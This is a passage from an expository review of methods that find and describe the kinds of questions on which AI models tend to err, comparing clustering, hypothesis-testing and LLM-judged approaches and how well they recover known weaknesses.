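
Most of IntegrAI's lead over SEAL did not come from contrast. IntegrAI scored 21 points higher even without outside examples, perhaps because its prompt included a worked example and asked for a single word, which was the form of the right answer. Adding outside examples gained another 1.9 points, less than the standard error of each score, which was about 3. Ten more rounds gained one point. Three other scores, which compare the wording of the description with the name, also rose slightly with outside examples. The prompts with and without outside examples differ in other ways too, so even these small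 gains may not come entirely from the contrast.

For the apple, contrast worked as intended. The description was "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" after five rounds with them. But the test is easier than the real task, because every region had a one-word name that often appeared in the captions, while real error regions may have no name.

Scoring longer descriptions is harder. For a region of highways at night with no cars, IntegrAI produced "highway during the night with various weather conditions and not congested with many cars". SEAL's label, "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions", leaves out the lack of cars, the one feature that separates the region from other highways at night. It still scored higher on two standard measures of caption quality. Those measures depend mainly on how much wording a label shares with a reference text, so a label can score well while omitting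 the detail that a user most needs.

### Checking that the sentence fits

A more direct test is to count how many of the examples the sentence fits. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) builds this count into a loop for developers of text classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. The method clusters the texts by their embeddings and keeps the clusters on which the classifier errs more often than overall. One language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, writes a description of each cluster. A second, Mixtral, reads examples from inside and outside the cluster and judges whether the description fits each one. GPT-3.5-turbo then uses these judgments to make the description more precise. The loop ends when the description fits more than 80% of the examples inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside, or after five rounds. Menon and Srivastava used two different models to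 reduce the risk that a model would approve its own descriptions.

These limits are less strict than they look. The top row of the first table shows a sentence that would just meet them on the invented test, and the error rate in that row is 25%, compared with 20% for the whole test. A limit of 2% outside the cluster would be closer to what a rule for users needs. The count also depends on Mixtral's judgment. Menon and Srivastava chose Mixtral because, of the open models they tried, it agreed most often with GPT-4-turbo, so they measured one model's judgments against another's.

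Refinement did not always change the descriptions much. One cluster of news articles included stories about a judge rejecting a law on blocking websites and a regulator claiming authority over internet telephony. The first description was "Sci/Tech news articles discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors". In the refined version, legal and regulatory issues in those sectors "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava consider the mention of debate more precise, but it is hard to see how a reader would sort articles differently with the refined version. It also drops the reference to science and technology news.

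They tested how useful the descriptions were by having a language model write new training examples from them and retraining the classifier. If a description captures a weakness, examples based on it should help repair that weakness. On the news articles, 1,000 new examples raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.4% with refined descriptions and to 81.0% with first drafts. Examples modelled directly on the cluster's members, without a description, raised it to 80.7%. On the other two datasets, one of questions and one of tweets about COVID, refined descriptions gained less than half a point over first drafts.

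The gain from refinement also shrank when a better model wrote the descriptions. With GPT-4-turbo in place of GPT-3.5-turbo, refinement raised accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9% on the news articles but lowered it from 81.1% to 79.6% on the dataset of questions. First drafts from a stronger model seem to need less correction, and both of these models are now old.

Menon and Srivastava also tested whether people could use the descriptions. They recruited 24 online workers, who saw either a description of a cluster or a set of examples from it and then judged whether new texts belonged there. To make this harder, the researchers chose outside texts that resembled those in the cluster. Workers with descriptions were right 79.2% of the time and workers with examples 62.5%, and the descriptions took slightly less time. The study was small, and recognising a member of a group is only part of using a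 failure rule, but the result supports teaching people with written descriptions rather than having them infer the pattern from examples.

### The sentences that participants read

Mozannar and colleagues print the descriptions from their two user studies, which are much vaguer than the highway example. In the first study, participants looked at blurred road pictures and decided whether there was a traffic light. All ten descriptions of regions begin with "depict various". One continues with city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", and another covers outdoor scenes "during the daytime or nighttime", which includes any time of day. The most specific describes mostly highways, at night and in clear weather. A participant could learn all ten and still not know which one applied to the next picture.

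Seven of the ten also list traffic lights among the things in the pictures. The participants had to decide whether a picture contained a traffic light, so they could not check this part of the description without first answering the question. A rule that depends on the answer is useless, even if it describes the region accurately. The captions apparently included traffic lights, and the method does not prevent a description from using the answer.

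The sentences may be vague for several reasons. They came from an earlier prompt that, according to the researchers, worked slightly worse than their later one. The pictures in some regions may also have had little in common, since IntegrAI matched planted regions poorly on road pictures. Another possible reason is that a region can depend on the model's answer as well as the picture, but the captions describe only the picture. If a region consisted of pictures in which the model had detected a light with low confidence, no summary of the captions could include that. Teaching with these regions improved accuracy, but participants also saw practice pictures, feedback and a gallery of images from each region, so the sentences may have contributed little.

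The descriptions of MMLU questions are clearer, but mostly because they restate the subjects. Of the 11 descriptions the paper lists, nine each match one of the 14 subjects in the study. Examples are "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", "Contains questions related to anatomy and physiology" and a description of questions on logical fallacies and syllogisms. This is unsurprising, since the algorithm had the subject names as input. The description of global statistics is more informative than its subject's name, Global Facts, because it also gives examples of topics.

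The other two descriptions are mixtures. One covers mathematical and quantitative questions, which are at least a recognisable category. The other is a catch-all for "various questions", with algebra, biology, public relations and statistics as examples.

Users can misapply even a clearly worded description. None of the descriptions is clearly about machine learning or moral scenarios, two of the 14 subjects. When Stringham and colleagues taught these descriptions to participants in 2025, the participants became worse at predicting the model's mistakes on both subjects, apparently because they matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. For example, a question about a moral scenario could seem to fit the description that mentions ethics, though the rest of that description concerns regulation, consumer rights and corporate transparency.

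### Accuracy against memory

Adding exceptions and contrasts to a description can bring it closer to the true boundary of a region, but it also makes the description longer and harder to remember. One of the driving descriptions is 40 words long and ends with a clause about examples outside the region, in "less common locations such as a parking lot". That clause is left over from the contrast in the prompt, and a participant would not know how to use it.

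Suppose a 40-word rule exactly fits the 90 questions about global statistics on the invented test, but users remember it and recognise that it applies on only a third of them. They avoid about 13 errors and give up about 17 right answers. A shorter rule fits the 90 questions in the third row of the first table, of which the model gets 35 wrong, and users recognise nine in ten of those 90. They avoid about 32 errors and give up about 50 right answers. The shorter rule is wrong about more questions, but it prevents more than twice as many errors. Which rule is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary search, and on how well people remember the rules. A test of the sentences alone cannot measure how well people remember them.

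Researchers usually settle this by limiting the length. The prompt that Mozannar and colleagues now recommend asks for no more than 20 words. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) describes a more recent method for sorting the errors of large language models. It allows at most 25 categories, and its default settings limit category names to 5 and descriptions to 30, presumably counted in words. Such limits keep the output readable, but a language model that has to describe a mixed region in 20 words will tend to use vague words like "various".

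Another option is to describe the errors with word combinations instead of sentences. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) looks for combinations that separate a model's wrong predictions from its right ones. It selects them using the minimum description length principle, which favours the shortest overall description of the data and so penalises long or repetitive lists. Such a pattern could catch a weakness on questions containing "except", which a summary by subject would miss. It is also clear whether an input fits, because the words are either there or not. But the pattern will miss a question that expresses the same exception differently, and a list of word combinations is probably harder to remember than a topic.

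If no short sentence can describe a region, it cannot become a good rule, however high its error rate. Mozannar and colleagues find regions before describing them, so they discover this problem only when a description turns out badly. They suggest that future methods combine the two steps and search only for regions that have an understandable description.

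## Methods that start from written hypotheses

Some methods write the descriptions first, so they never produce a group of questions that nobody can describe. A language model proposes statements such as "the question asks for a global statistic". The researcher then finds the questions that fit each statement and counts how many of them the tested model got wrong. The error rate is measured on all the questions that fit the description users will read. When a method finds a region first and describes it afterward, the region's error rate can be much higher than that of all the questions its description fits.

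Writing the hypotheses first also makes it possible to search without embeddings. The statement "contains the word 'except'" fits questions with that word in any subject, so the search can find a weakness on them if the statement is among the proposals. Research on image models has also moved toward this approach. In LADDER and, since December 2025, SliceLens, a language model proposes hypotheses about where an image model fails, and the system then tests them.

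### Direct prompting

The simplest method generates hypotheses without testing them. Stringham and colleagues put all the questions that a model had got wrong into one prompt and asked GPT-4o for the most salient hypotheses about when the model fails. They gave three examples, including "contains negation words in the question". They also asked for concise, specific statements, warned against vague words such as "complex" or "ambiguous", and allowed GPT-4o to answer "None" if the questions had nothing distinctive in common. In one version they fixed the number of hypotheses, and in another they let GPT-4o decide.

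GPT-4o reads the questions themselves, so it can notice shared wording or a shared step in the solution. But it sees only the questions the model got wrong, although the prompt describes the goal as finding what distinguishes them from the others. So, as with clustering only the wrong answers, GPT-4o can't tell a real weakness from a subject that is common on the test.

The instructions add to the problem. Stringham and colleagues asked for statements that describe as many as possible of the questions the model got wrong, ideally all of them, regardless of how many right answers the statements also fit. Some of the results were good, such as "Contains a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division", which a user could check against a new problem. Others were too broad. For example, "requires knowledge of specific medical or biological terms" must fit most of the health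 questions on the test.

Stringham and colleagues also tried adding the tested model's written reasoning to the prompts, in direct prompting and the other methods. Where this made the results worse, the descriptions contained fewer mathematical concepts and more general remarks about a problem's complexity or number of steps. This may be because worked solutions to very different problems are similarly long.

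### D5: comparing wrong answers with right ones

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced D5, a general tool that takes two collections of texts and a goal, such as comparing the side effects that patients report for two drugs, and looks for statements that are true more often of one collection than of the other. To find a model's weaknesses, a researcher uses the questions the model got wrong as one collection and the questions it got right as the other.

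1. The researchers split each collection in half and set one half aside for a final check.
2. They showed GPT-3 a few random texts from the other half of each collection, together with the goal, and asked for hypotheses. They repeated this with different texts until they had 60.
3. A second language model, Flan-T5, judged for each text whether each hypothesis was true of it. Zhong and colleagues had trained it further on human judgments of this kind.
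4. For each hypothesis, they subtracted the share of texts it fitted in one collection from the share it fitted in the other. They kept the hypothesis only if a statistical test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 0.001.

To confirm a result, they then had people judge samples from the half they had set aside.

In the notation for coverage and error ratio, where G is the group of questions that a hypothesis fits, W the wrong answers and R the right ones, the difference in step 4 is

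V = |G ∩ W| / |W| − |G ∩ R| / |R|

The first term is the coverage, and the second is the share of right answers that a user would give up by following the rule. V is positive exactly when the group has a higher ratio of wrong to right answers than the whole test, since |G ∩ W| / |W| > |G ∩ R| / |R| is equivalent to |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ R| > |W| / |R|.

On the invented test of 1,000 questions with 200 errors, "global statistics" fitted 40 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so V = 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. "Complex problems" fitted 150 and 550, so V = 0.75 − 0.69 = 0.06. V therefore ranks the more useful group first, which multiplying error ratio by coverage did not. But V can still give broad statements high scores. A statement that fitted 120 wrong answers and 320 right ones would score 0.20, although the model gets only 27% of those questions wrong.

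Zhong and colleagues measured how much the check helps on 300 artificial problems, each with two collections that differed in a known way. The highest-scoring of GPT-4's hypotheses matched the known difference in 27% of the problems, compared with 8% for one chosen at random. The right hypothesis was often among the proposals, and checking made it much easier to pick out, but the method still missed nearly three quarters of the differences.

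In their tests, Stringham and colleagues used GPT-4o both to propose and to check D5's hypotheses, so the model judged its own output. In most of these tests, D5 matched the known weaknesses less closely than direct prompting did, despite the extra checking.

The checker also tends to overestimate differences. Zhong and colleagues compared reviews of Air Canada with reviews of its low-price subsidiary. The checker found that a complaint about legroom was 38 percentage points more common in the subsidiary's reviews, but people reading a sample from the reserved half found a gap of 16 points. For a statement about the informal tone of some texts, the checker found a gap of 24 points and people found 8. Some of the overestimate comes from the checker's mistakes, and some probably comes from scoring the hypotheses on the half that had suggested them, where chance differences look real.

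### Allowing for luck

Checking the hypotheses means counting errors and then adjusting for the number of hypotheses tried. Suppose a language model proposes 60 hypotheses for the invented test, on which the tested model gets 20% of questions wrong. The table shows five of them. Its last column gives the p-value, which is the probability that a model with a 20% error rate would make at least that many errors on a group of that size by chance.

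| Hypothesis: the question... | Questions it fits | Wrong | Error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks for a global statistic | 90 | 40 | 44% | below 0.000001 |
| contains the word "except" | 50 | 19 | 38% | 0.0025 |
| asks which of two events came first | 50 | 17 | 34% | 0.014 |
| mentions a chemical element | 50 | 16 | 32% | 0.031 |
| is complex | 700 | 150 | 21% | 0.18 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, four of these would count as weaknesses. But about three of 60 hypotheses would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the results for events and chemical elements may well be due to chance. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008, and only the global statistics hypothesis passes.

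The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Zhong and colleagues used, is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. For a limit of 10%, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.10 × 1/60 ≈ 0.0017, the second with 0.10 × 2/60 ≈ 0.0033, the third with 0.10 × 3/60 = 0.005, and so on. The researcher then keeps every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Here, those are "global statistic" and "except". The other 55 hypotheses don't change this result if their p-values are above 0.10.

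Zhong and colleagues ran D5 on 675 comparisons from business, politics, health and other fields, which produced 3,296 statements. They picked 21 for people to check, partly because these seemed likely to hold up, and 13 passed the procedure at a 10% limit. The checking cost about $1,500, so they did not check the rest.

A hypothesis needs high enough coverage and a high enough error ratio, as well as a small p-value, to give a useful rule. On a test ten times as large with the same error rates, the p-value for "complex" would fall to about 0.002, but the rule would be just as useless. The p-value would fall because a large test can detect a difference of one or two percentage points.

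Methods that don't allow for luck can report many false patterns. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as how often an image generator draws orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported by existing methods were false. Madras and colleagues then used half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test each one on new data, and applied a correction for luck. The share of false patterns fell to around their target of 10%, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

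Their correction replaces p-values with e-values, which are large when the evidence is strong and average at most 1 when there is no real effect. One standard conversion is 0.5 / √p. With 60 hypotheses and a 10% limit, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 600, and two findings need at least 300 each. The global statistics hypothesis has an e-value above 1,000 and passes. "Except" has an e-value of 10 and fails, although it passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

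In exchange, the guarantee holds even when the hypotheses overlap, which is not true of the older procedure in general. Proposed hypotheses often overlap. D5, for example, sometimes returned the same finding twice in different words, such as two statements about rude airline staff. Madras and colleagues also developed a method called DISCO that sets its threshold by the number of hypotheses actually tested, so researchers don't have to guess that number in advance. It found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

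### EvalTree: a phrase for every question

*EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, March 2025) uses a language model to write a phrase describing each question, then clusters the phrases.

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill that it requires, leaving out the question's details.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers.
3. K-means, the clustering algorithm described earlier, divides the questions into between two and ten clusters, whichever number separates them best. It then divides each cluster in the same way. The result is a tree, with the whole benchmark at the top and single questions at the bottom.
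4. GPT-4o mini names each cluster by summarising the phrases below it, working up from the bottom.

The method uses the tested model's results only after this step. The researcher chooses an accuracy threshold and works down the tree from the top. At each cluster, a binomial test, the same kind as in the table above, checks whether the model's accuracy is significantly below the threshold at the 5% level. The method reports the cluster as a weakness if accuracy is significantly below the threshold both there and in every subcluster with at least 20 questions. Otherwise the search moves down a level. This prevents the method from reporting "algebra" when the model handles the four basic operations well and fails only at abstract algebra.

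The clustering does not depend on which questions the model got wrong, so the clusters can't shift to include a few chance errors, as IntegrAI's regions can. A cluster could still be selected by chance, and Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests, though they suggest doing so by adjusting the threshold.

This way of identifying weak clusters works better for large clusters than for small ones. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B got 48.7% of the problems right on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and the threshold was 40%. A cluster of 20 questions counts as weak only if the model got three or fewer right, which would happen by chance about once in 500 on questions of average difficulty. But a cluster of six counts if the model got all six wrong, which would happen nearly once in 50. A tree built on 4,000 questions probably has many clusters of that size, so a few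 of the reported weaknesses could be due to chance.

The results on new questions were mostly good. Zeng and colleagues had EvalTree and two older methods each list ten weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B, then measured the model's accuracy on unseen problems that fitted each description. EvalTree's list included polynomial equations and their complex roots (16.7% accuracy), recursive sequences (25%), and number systems (46.5%, barely below the model's average). TextDiff, an older method and a forerunner of D5, listed matrices and determinants, but the model got 60% of those problems right.

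Zeng and colleagues also planted ten weaknesses in the results of a simulated model. In the version with the largest drop in accuracy, the model answered 70% of ordinary problems correctly and 14% of those that fell under one planted weakness.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of questions fitting a reported weakness that also fit a planted one, averaged over the reported weaknesses. Recall is the share of each planted weakness that the reported ones cover, averaged over the planted weaknesses. QualEval, which sorts all questions into a single list of 20 skills, reported categories so broad that they covered practically every question. EvalTree was far more precise, but about 30% of the questions that fit its descriptions were outside the planted weaknesses, even though the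 planted drop in performance was very large.

EvalTree also costs less to run than TextDiff, because it calls a language model about once per question and once per cluster. TextDiff has to check every question against every proposed weakness, and with 20 weaknesses it cost about 20 times as much. EvalTree's descriptions can also guide further training. In a proof-of-concept experiment, Zeng and colleagues generated 128 new training problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found. Training on them raised Llama's accuracy on MATH from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from training on general mathematics problems.

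Turning the descriptions into rules for users would be harder. GPT-4o mini wrote each phrase after seeing the solution, so a phrase may name something that the user doesn't know the question involves. For example, one reported weakness concerns polynomials and their roots "using Vieta's formulas", but a student who recognises that a problem calls for them is probably already close to solving it.

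A model can also score poorly on a cluster because of how its answers were graded. Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a cluster about ethical and inclusive communication. Nearly a fifth of the requests in that cluster were toxic, about four times the share on the whole site. When one answer was toxic and the other was not, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 had apparently lost votes for refusing, so there is little need to warn users about this result.

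### Language models as membership checkers

All these counts depend on deciding which questions a statement fits. Keyword search rarely works. Among hotel reviews about location, searching for the word "location" found only 6%, and searching for a hand-built list of alternatives found 65%. Researchers now usually ask a language model a yes-or-no question about each text.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called SemSlicer. A developer who suspects a weakness enters a word or phrase, such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a question ("Is the text related to muslim?"). GPT-4 Turbo can optionally improve the question and label eight example texts. A smaller and cheaper model, Flan-T5, then answers the question for every text in the dataset. Checking 6,000 online comments for one group cost between $0.26 and $9.56, while Yang and colleagues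 estimated that human workers would cost $432.

The researchers tested the tool on 26 groups of texts whose members they already knew, using the F1 score, which is high only if the tool finds most of the members and includes few other texts. The average score ranged from 58 to 76 out of 100, depending on the set-up. On short texts written specifically to test hate-speech detectors, the best set-up averaged 92. On real online comments, where each group made up less than 3% of the texts, the best average was 59. For comments about men, no set-up scored above 33.

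Rare groups are hard to check because even a low rate of false alarms brings in more outsiders than members. Suppose a group has 20 questions on the invented test and the model got ten of them wrong. A checker finds 18 of the 20, including nine the model got wrong, but mistakenly adds 5% of the other 980 questions. The model got about nine or ten of these 49 extra questions wrong. The group's error rate then appears to be about 28% instead of 50%, and the method may miss a real weakness.

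A rough checker can still find weaknesses when the group or the drop in accuracy is large. The classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested did significantly worse on seven of the 26 groups than on the rest of the data, and the tool identified all seven. It also wrongly flagged an eighth group, texts about gay people. The classifier was right on 70.6% of these texts, slightly above its overall accuracy, but on only 63.8% of the texts the tool picked for this group, so a researcher relying on the tool would have written a false rule that the classifier does worse on texts about gay people.

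A newer model than Flan-T5, which is now several generations old, would make fewer mistakes of this kind. But no model can correctly check a statement that has no clear meaning. If a language model calls a question "complex" whenever it is hard, the hypothesis "complex" could pass every test, because models do err more on hard questions. The rule would help only users who can judge difficulty in the same way.

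### What a model does not think to propose

A method that starts from hypotheses can find only the weaknesses that its language model proposes, and language models may tend to propose familiar ones, such as negation, long calculations and obscure facts. They might never propose, for example, that the tested model does badly on questions whose options are in alphabetical order. Methods based on embeddings can return a region that nobody expected, even if they describe it badly.

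A recent experiment suggests that language models can propose good hypotheses about why models behave oddly. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers described odd behaviours of language models without giving the causes, which other researchers had already worked out. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with answers left in the original language. The researchers asked several models for their five best explanations, ten times each. For every model and behaviour, the known cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and it was most often the first guess. But someone had already noticed and described each behaviour. Finding a weakness on a test means noticing the pattern among hundreds of mistakes, which is probably harder.

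In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a language model reads each question the tested system got wrong, along with the correct answer and the system's answer, and writes an analysis of the mistake. It then groups the analyses into types of error and counts each type. This can reveal mistakes that can't be seen from the question alone, such as ignoring part of a document. But the types describe mistakes in answers, and a user has to decide whether to rely on the model before knowing whether its answer contains one. The counts also cover only failures, so a common type of error may simply come from a common type of question, as with direct prompting.

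A researcher also can't check a hypothesis on a benchmark with no relevant questions. Some newer systems, such as *ProbeLLM* (2026), therefore write new test questions as they search for failures, so the reference answers may be wrong too.

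## How well the discovered rules match known weaknesses

The 2023 lesson on GPT-3.5-turbo may have failed because the model's errors were too scattered to form groups worth teaching, or because the search missed groups that did exist. Stringham and colleagues tested these explanations separately, using meta-labels to identify weaknesses before running any search.

### Weaknesses that the labels reveal

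The researchers grouped each test's questions by label and calculated each group's error ratio. They counted a group as a known weakness if its ratio was at least 0.5. One test was MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade, on which they compared GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o. The others were the mathematics and health subjects of MMLU.

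| Test | Model | Groups at or above 0.5 | Share of all errors in them | Share outside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% | 88.8% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 (every subject) | 100% | 0% |

Teachable groups exist, at least for these models and tests. Stringham and colleagues conclude that the 2023 lesson failed for some reason other than a lack of such groups. They also found groups above the cutoff in philosophy, law, physics and chemistry, but not in history or biology.

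The last column matters more to a user, because someone who followed GPT-4o's one rule perfectly would get no warning for 88.8% of its errors. Those errors were spread over nearly 50 other skills, which averaged a little under 2% of all errors each. Even with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, a user who had learned five rules would get no warning for more than 60% of the errors.

A lower cutoff would cover more errors, but users would give up more right answers and have more rules to remember. At an error ratio of 0.5, a user who avoids the model gives up two right answers for every wrong one avoided. At 0.25, the user gives up four. For a model that is usually right, there may be no cutoff at which a short list of rules covers most of the errors and still leaves the model useful.

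The apparent best case, MMLU mathematics, amounts to a single rule, "do not rely on GPT-3.5-turbo for mathematics", which people could find without an automatic search.

The analysis also leaves out what may be the worst weakness, a MathCAMPS skill on which accuracy was 0%. The skill's code, 8.EE.C.8, stands for pairs of simultaneous linear equations in the US school curriculum. Stringham and colleagues excluded the skill so that an extreme value would not skew the results. The error ratio divides by the number of right answers, so it has no finite value here. The problems have two-part answers, so an automatic grader may have rejected correct answers because of their format. But if the failures are real, the coverage figures for MathCAMPS are too low, and this is the skill users would most need to hear about.

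The number of known weaknesses varied a lot between models on the same problems. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had seven each, and Claude 3 Opus had four. Stringham and colleagues imagine two researchers who both use MathCAMPS and the same cutoff, one with GPT-4o and the other with GPT-3.5-turbo. Participants in one study would learn one rule and those in the other would learn five, so the researchers could disagree about whether teaching works just because they picked different models.

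### Scoring the match

With the known weaknesses in hand, Stringham and colleagues ran four search methods and checked whether the descriptions matched. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, compared each description with each known weakness and rated the match from 1 to 5. Suppose the known weakness is adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing fractions. The instructions to the judge give these examples:

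- 5 (perfect): problems that use the four arithmetic operations with fractions
- 4 (strong): problems with fractions that use different operations
- 3 (moderate): solving problems with fractions
- 2 (weak): working with number operations
- 1 (no match): solving geometry problems

Each known weakness gets the score of its best match, and the method's final score is the average over all known weaknesses. Stringham and colleagues call this final score "recall", but recall usually means the share of weaknesses found, which this score doesn't measure. A method that found nothing would still score 1, and a score of 3 doesn't mean that a method found three fifths of the weaknesses.

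To check the judge, one person also rated the descriptions from direct prompting, the method in which GPT-4o reads all the wrongly answered questions at once. The person's ratings differed from the judge's by 0.051 points on average. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.744 or 0.838, depending on how heavily large disagreements count. If all three figures describe the same ratings, a kappa of 0.744 implies that two people rating at random, in the same proportions, would have differed by only 0.2 points. Most of the ratings must then have been identical, which makes a small average difference likely even by chance. The kappas are therefore the better evidence, and they show good agreement with one person on one method's descriptions.

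The table gives the scores when the methods saw only the questions, without the tested model's reasoning.

| Model and test | Known weaknesses | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
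| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting scored between 2.86 and 4.47, and IntegrAI between 2.40 and 3.13. Direct prompting, the simpler method, did better in five of the seven cases, tied in one and lost in one. Stringham and colleagues say it nearly recovers the known weaknesses. That seems generous, because it scored above 4 only on MMLU mathematics, where every subject was a known weakness and almost any description of hard mathematics would match one of them. The mapper graphs had both the best and the worst scores in the table.

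Adding the tested model's written reasoning had mixed results. Direct prompting improved in three cases and got worse in four, with the largest drop on MMLU health, from 3.50 to 2.17. IntegrAI improved in three, got worse in three and stayed the same in one.

In the scores, a single weakness was not consistently easier to find than five or seven, though Stringham and colleagues had expected it to be. Direct prompting did much better on Claude 3 Haiku than on Claude 3 Sonnet, although each had seven known weaknesses. Seven cases are too few to say what makes a weakness easy to find.

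### What a score of 3 is worth

Most of the scores in the table are near 3. Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions and judged that those scoring 4 generally describe the weakness in enough detail for teaching. Those scoring 3 often omit key aspects and can mislead, and those scoring 2 are too inaccurate to use.

One known weakness on MathCAMPS was multiplying and dividing with fractions. A description that scored 3 mentioned word problems with several operations on fractions in sequence. A user who learned it would be careful with some of the right problems but would trust the model on a single division of fractions. A description that scored 2 warned about complicated fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", which are the wrong operations.

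On MMLU mathematics, IntegrAI scored 3 for abstract algebra. It described the weakness as complex mathematical problem-solving, as distinct from basic arithmetic. This would reassure a user about easier questions, but elementary mathematics was also one of the five known weaknesses.

No method scored a 4 on virology. The closest description was about biological or biochemical mechanisms, which also fits much of medicine. But many of MMLU's virology questions are faulty, and "errors" that come from a bad answer key share no pattern that a search could find. A method may have lost points for failing to describe a weakness that was partly in the test.

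### Problems with the test itself

The known weaknesses overlap, so the counts overstate how many distinct ones there are. All four of Claude 3 Opus's known weaknesses involve fractions: using the four operations on them, adding and subtracting them, adding and subtracting them on a number line, and solving word problems that contain them. The curriculum lists these as separate skills, but the single rule "do not rely on this model for fractions" might be more useful to a user. The judge would probably score that rule about a 3 because it doesn't name the operations.

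The scoring can also credit one description several times. In the paper, the judge rated the description "requires addition of fractions" 3, 2, 3 and 3 against Opus's four weaknesses. Under the written definition, a method that returned only this description would therefore score 2.75, not far below IntegrAI's 3.00 for the same model. The worked example suggests another rule, in which each description keeps its best rating, and the description alone would then score 3.00. Stringham and colleagues do not report what a generic list of guesses would score, so it is hard to tell how much of a score of 3 is due to the search.

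The same difficulty arises with *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding weaknesses in image models. Researchers can describe a weakness broadly or narrowly, so the discovered groups may split or merge the known ones, and recall depends on the rules for counting a match. Much of the earlier work avoids this by checking only whether the top few items in a discovered group belong to a known one. That measure varies less, but it ignores the wording of the group's description, which is all that a user gets.

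Stringham and colleagues also gave the methods the number of weaknesses to find, which nobody would know for a new model. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a study of image models, chose the number without knowing the answer by running several clustering methods with between 2 and 20 groups and keeping the number that gave the most clearly separated clusters. This is fairer, but clearly separated clusters are not necessarily separate weaknesses.

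Fixing the number of descriptions hides another problem, which is that the score doesn't penalize false descriptions, those that match nothing. If a method had to return exactly five descriptions, each false one would take a place that a correct one could have filled, so it could lower the score indirectly. If the method could return thirty, false descriptions would not lower its score, and users would have to learn all thirty. Stringham and colleagues call comparing the full lists an open challenge.

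A description may also be correct even if it matches no label. For example, if GPT-3.5-turbo fails on word problems that include an irrelevant number, a method that noticed this would get a 1 because no MathCAMPS skill corresponds to it. *BehaviorBox* (2025) makes the related point that searching by label only works when the data contains the right categories. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* gives some evidence that labels can differ from the causes of errors. On three difficult benchmarks meant mainly to test reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and came from things like miscounting, miscalculating or leaving out something the question required.

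Zeng and colleagues tested descriptions without using labels, by measuring Llama's accuracy on unseen problems that fitted each one. A correct description passes this test even if no label exists for it. However, the test can't show what a method missed, so it should be used alongside a comparison with labels.

### Does this explain the 2023 result?

Stringham and colleagues suggest that inaccurate descriptions from IntegrAI may have contributed to the failure of the 2023 lesson. In their tests, IntegrAI recovered weaknesses in mathematics and health poorly. But they ran it in a mode that uses only the model's errors, whereas in 2023 it also used data on people's answers and their habits of trusting the model.

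The descriptions that participants read in 2023 would also have scored quite well on this test, since nine of the eleven restated a school subject. Participants' accuracy did not rise, even though most rules in that lesson were close to the labels. Poor descriptions therefore probably explain less of that result than the match scores suggest. Coverage may explain more, and so may what people do with a correct warning.

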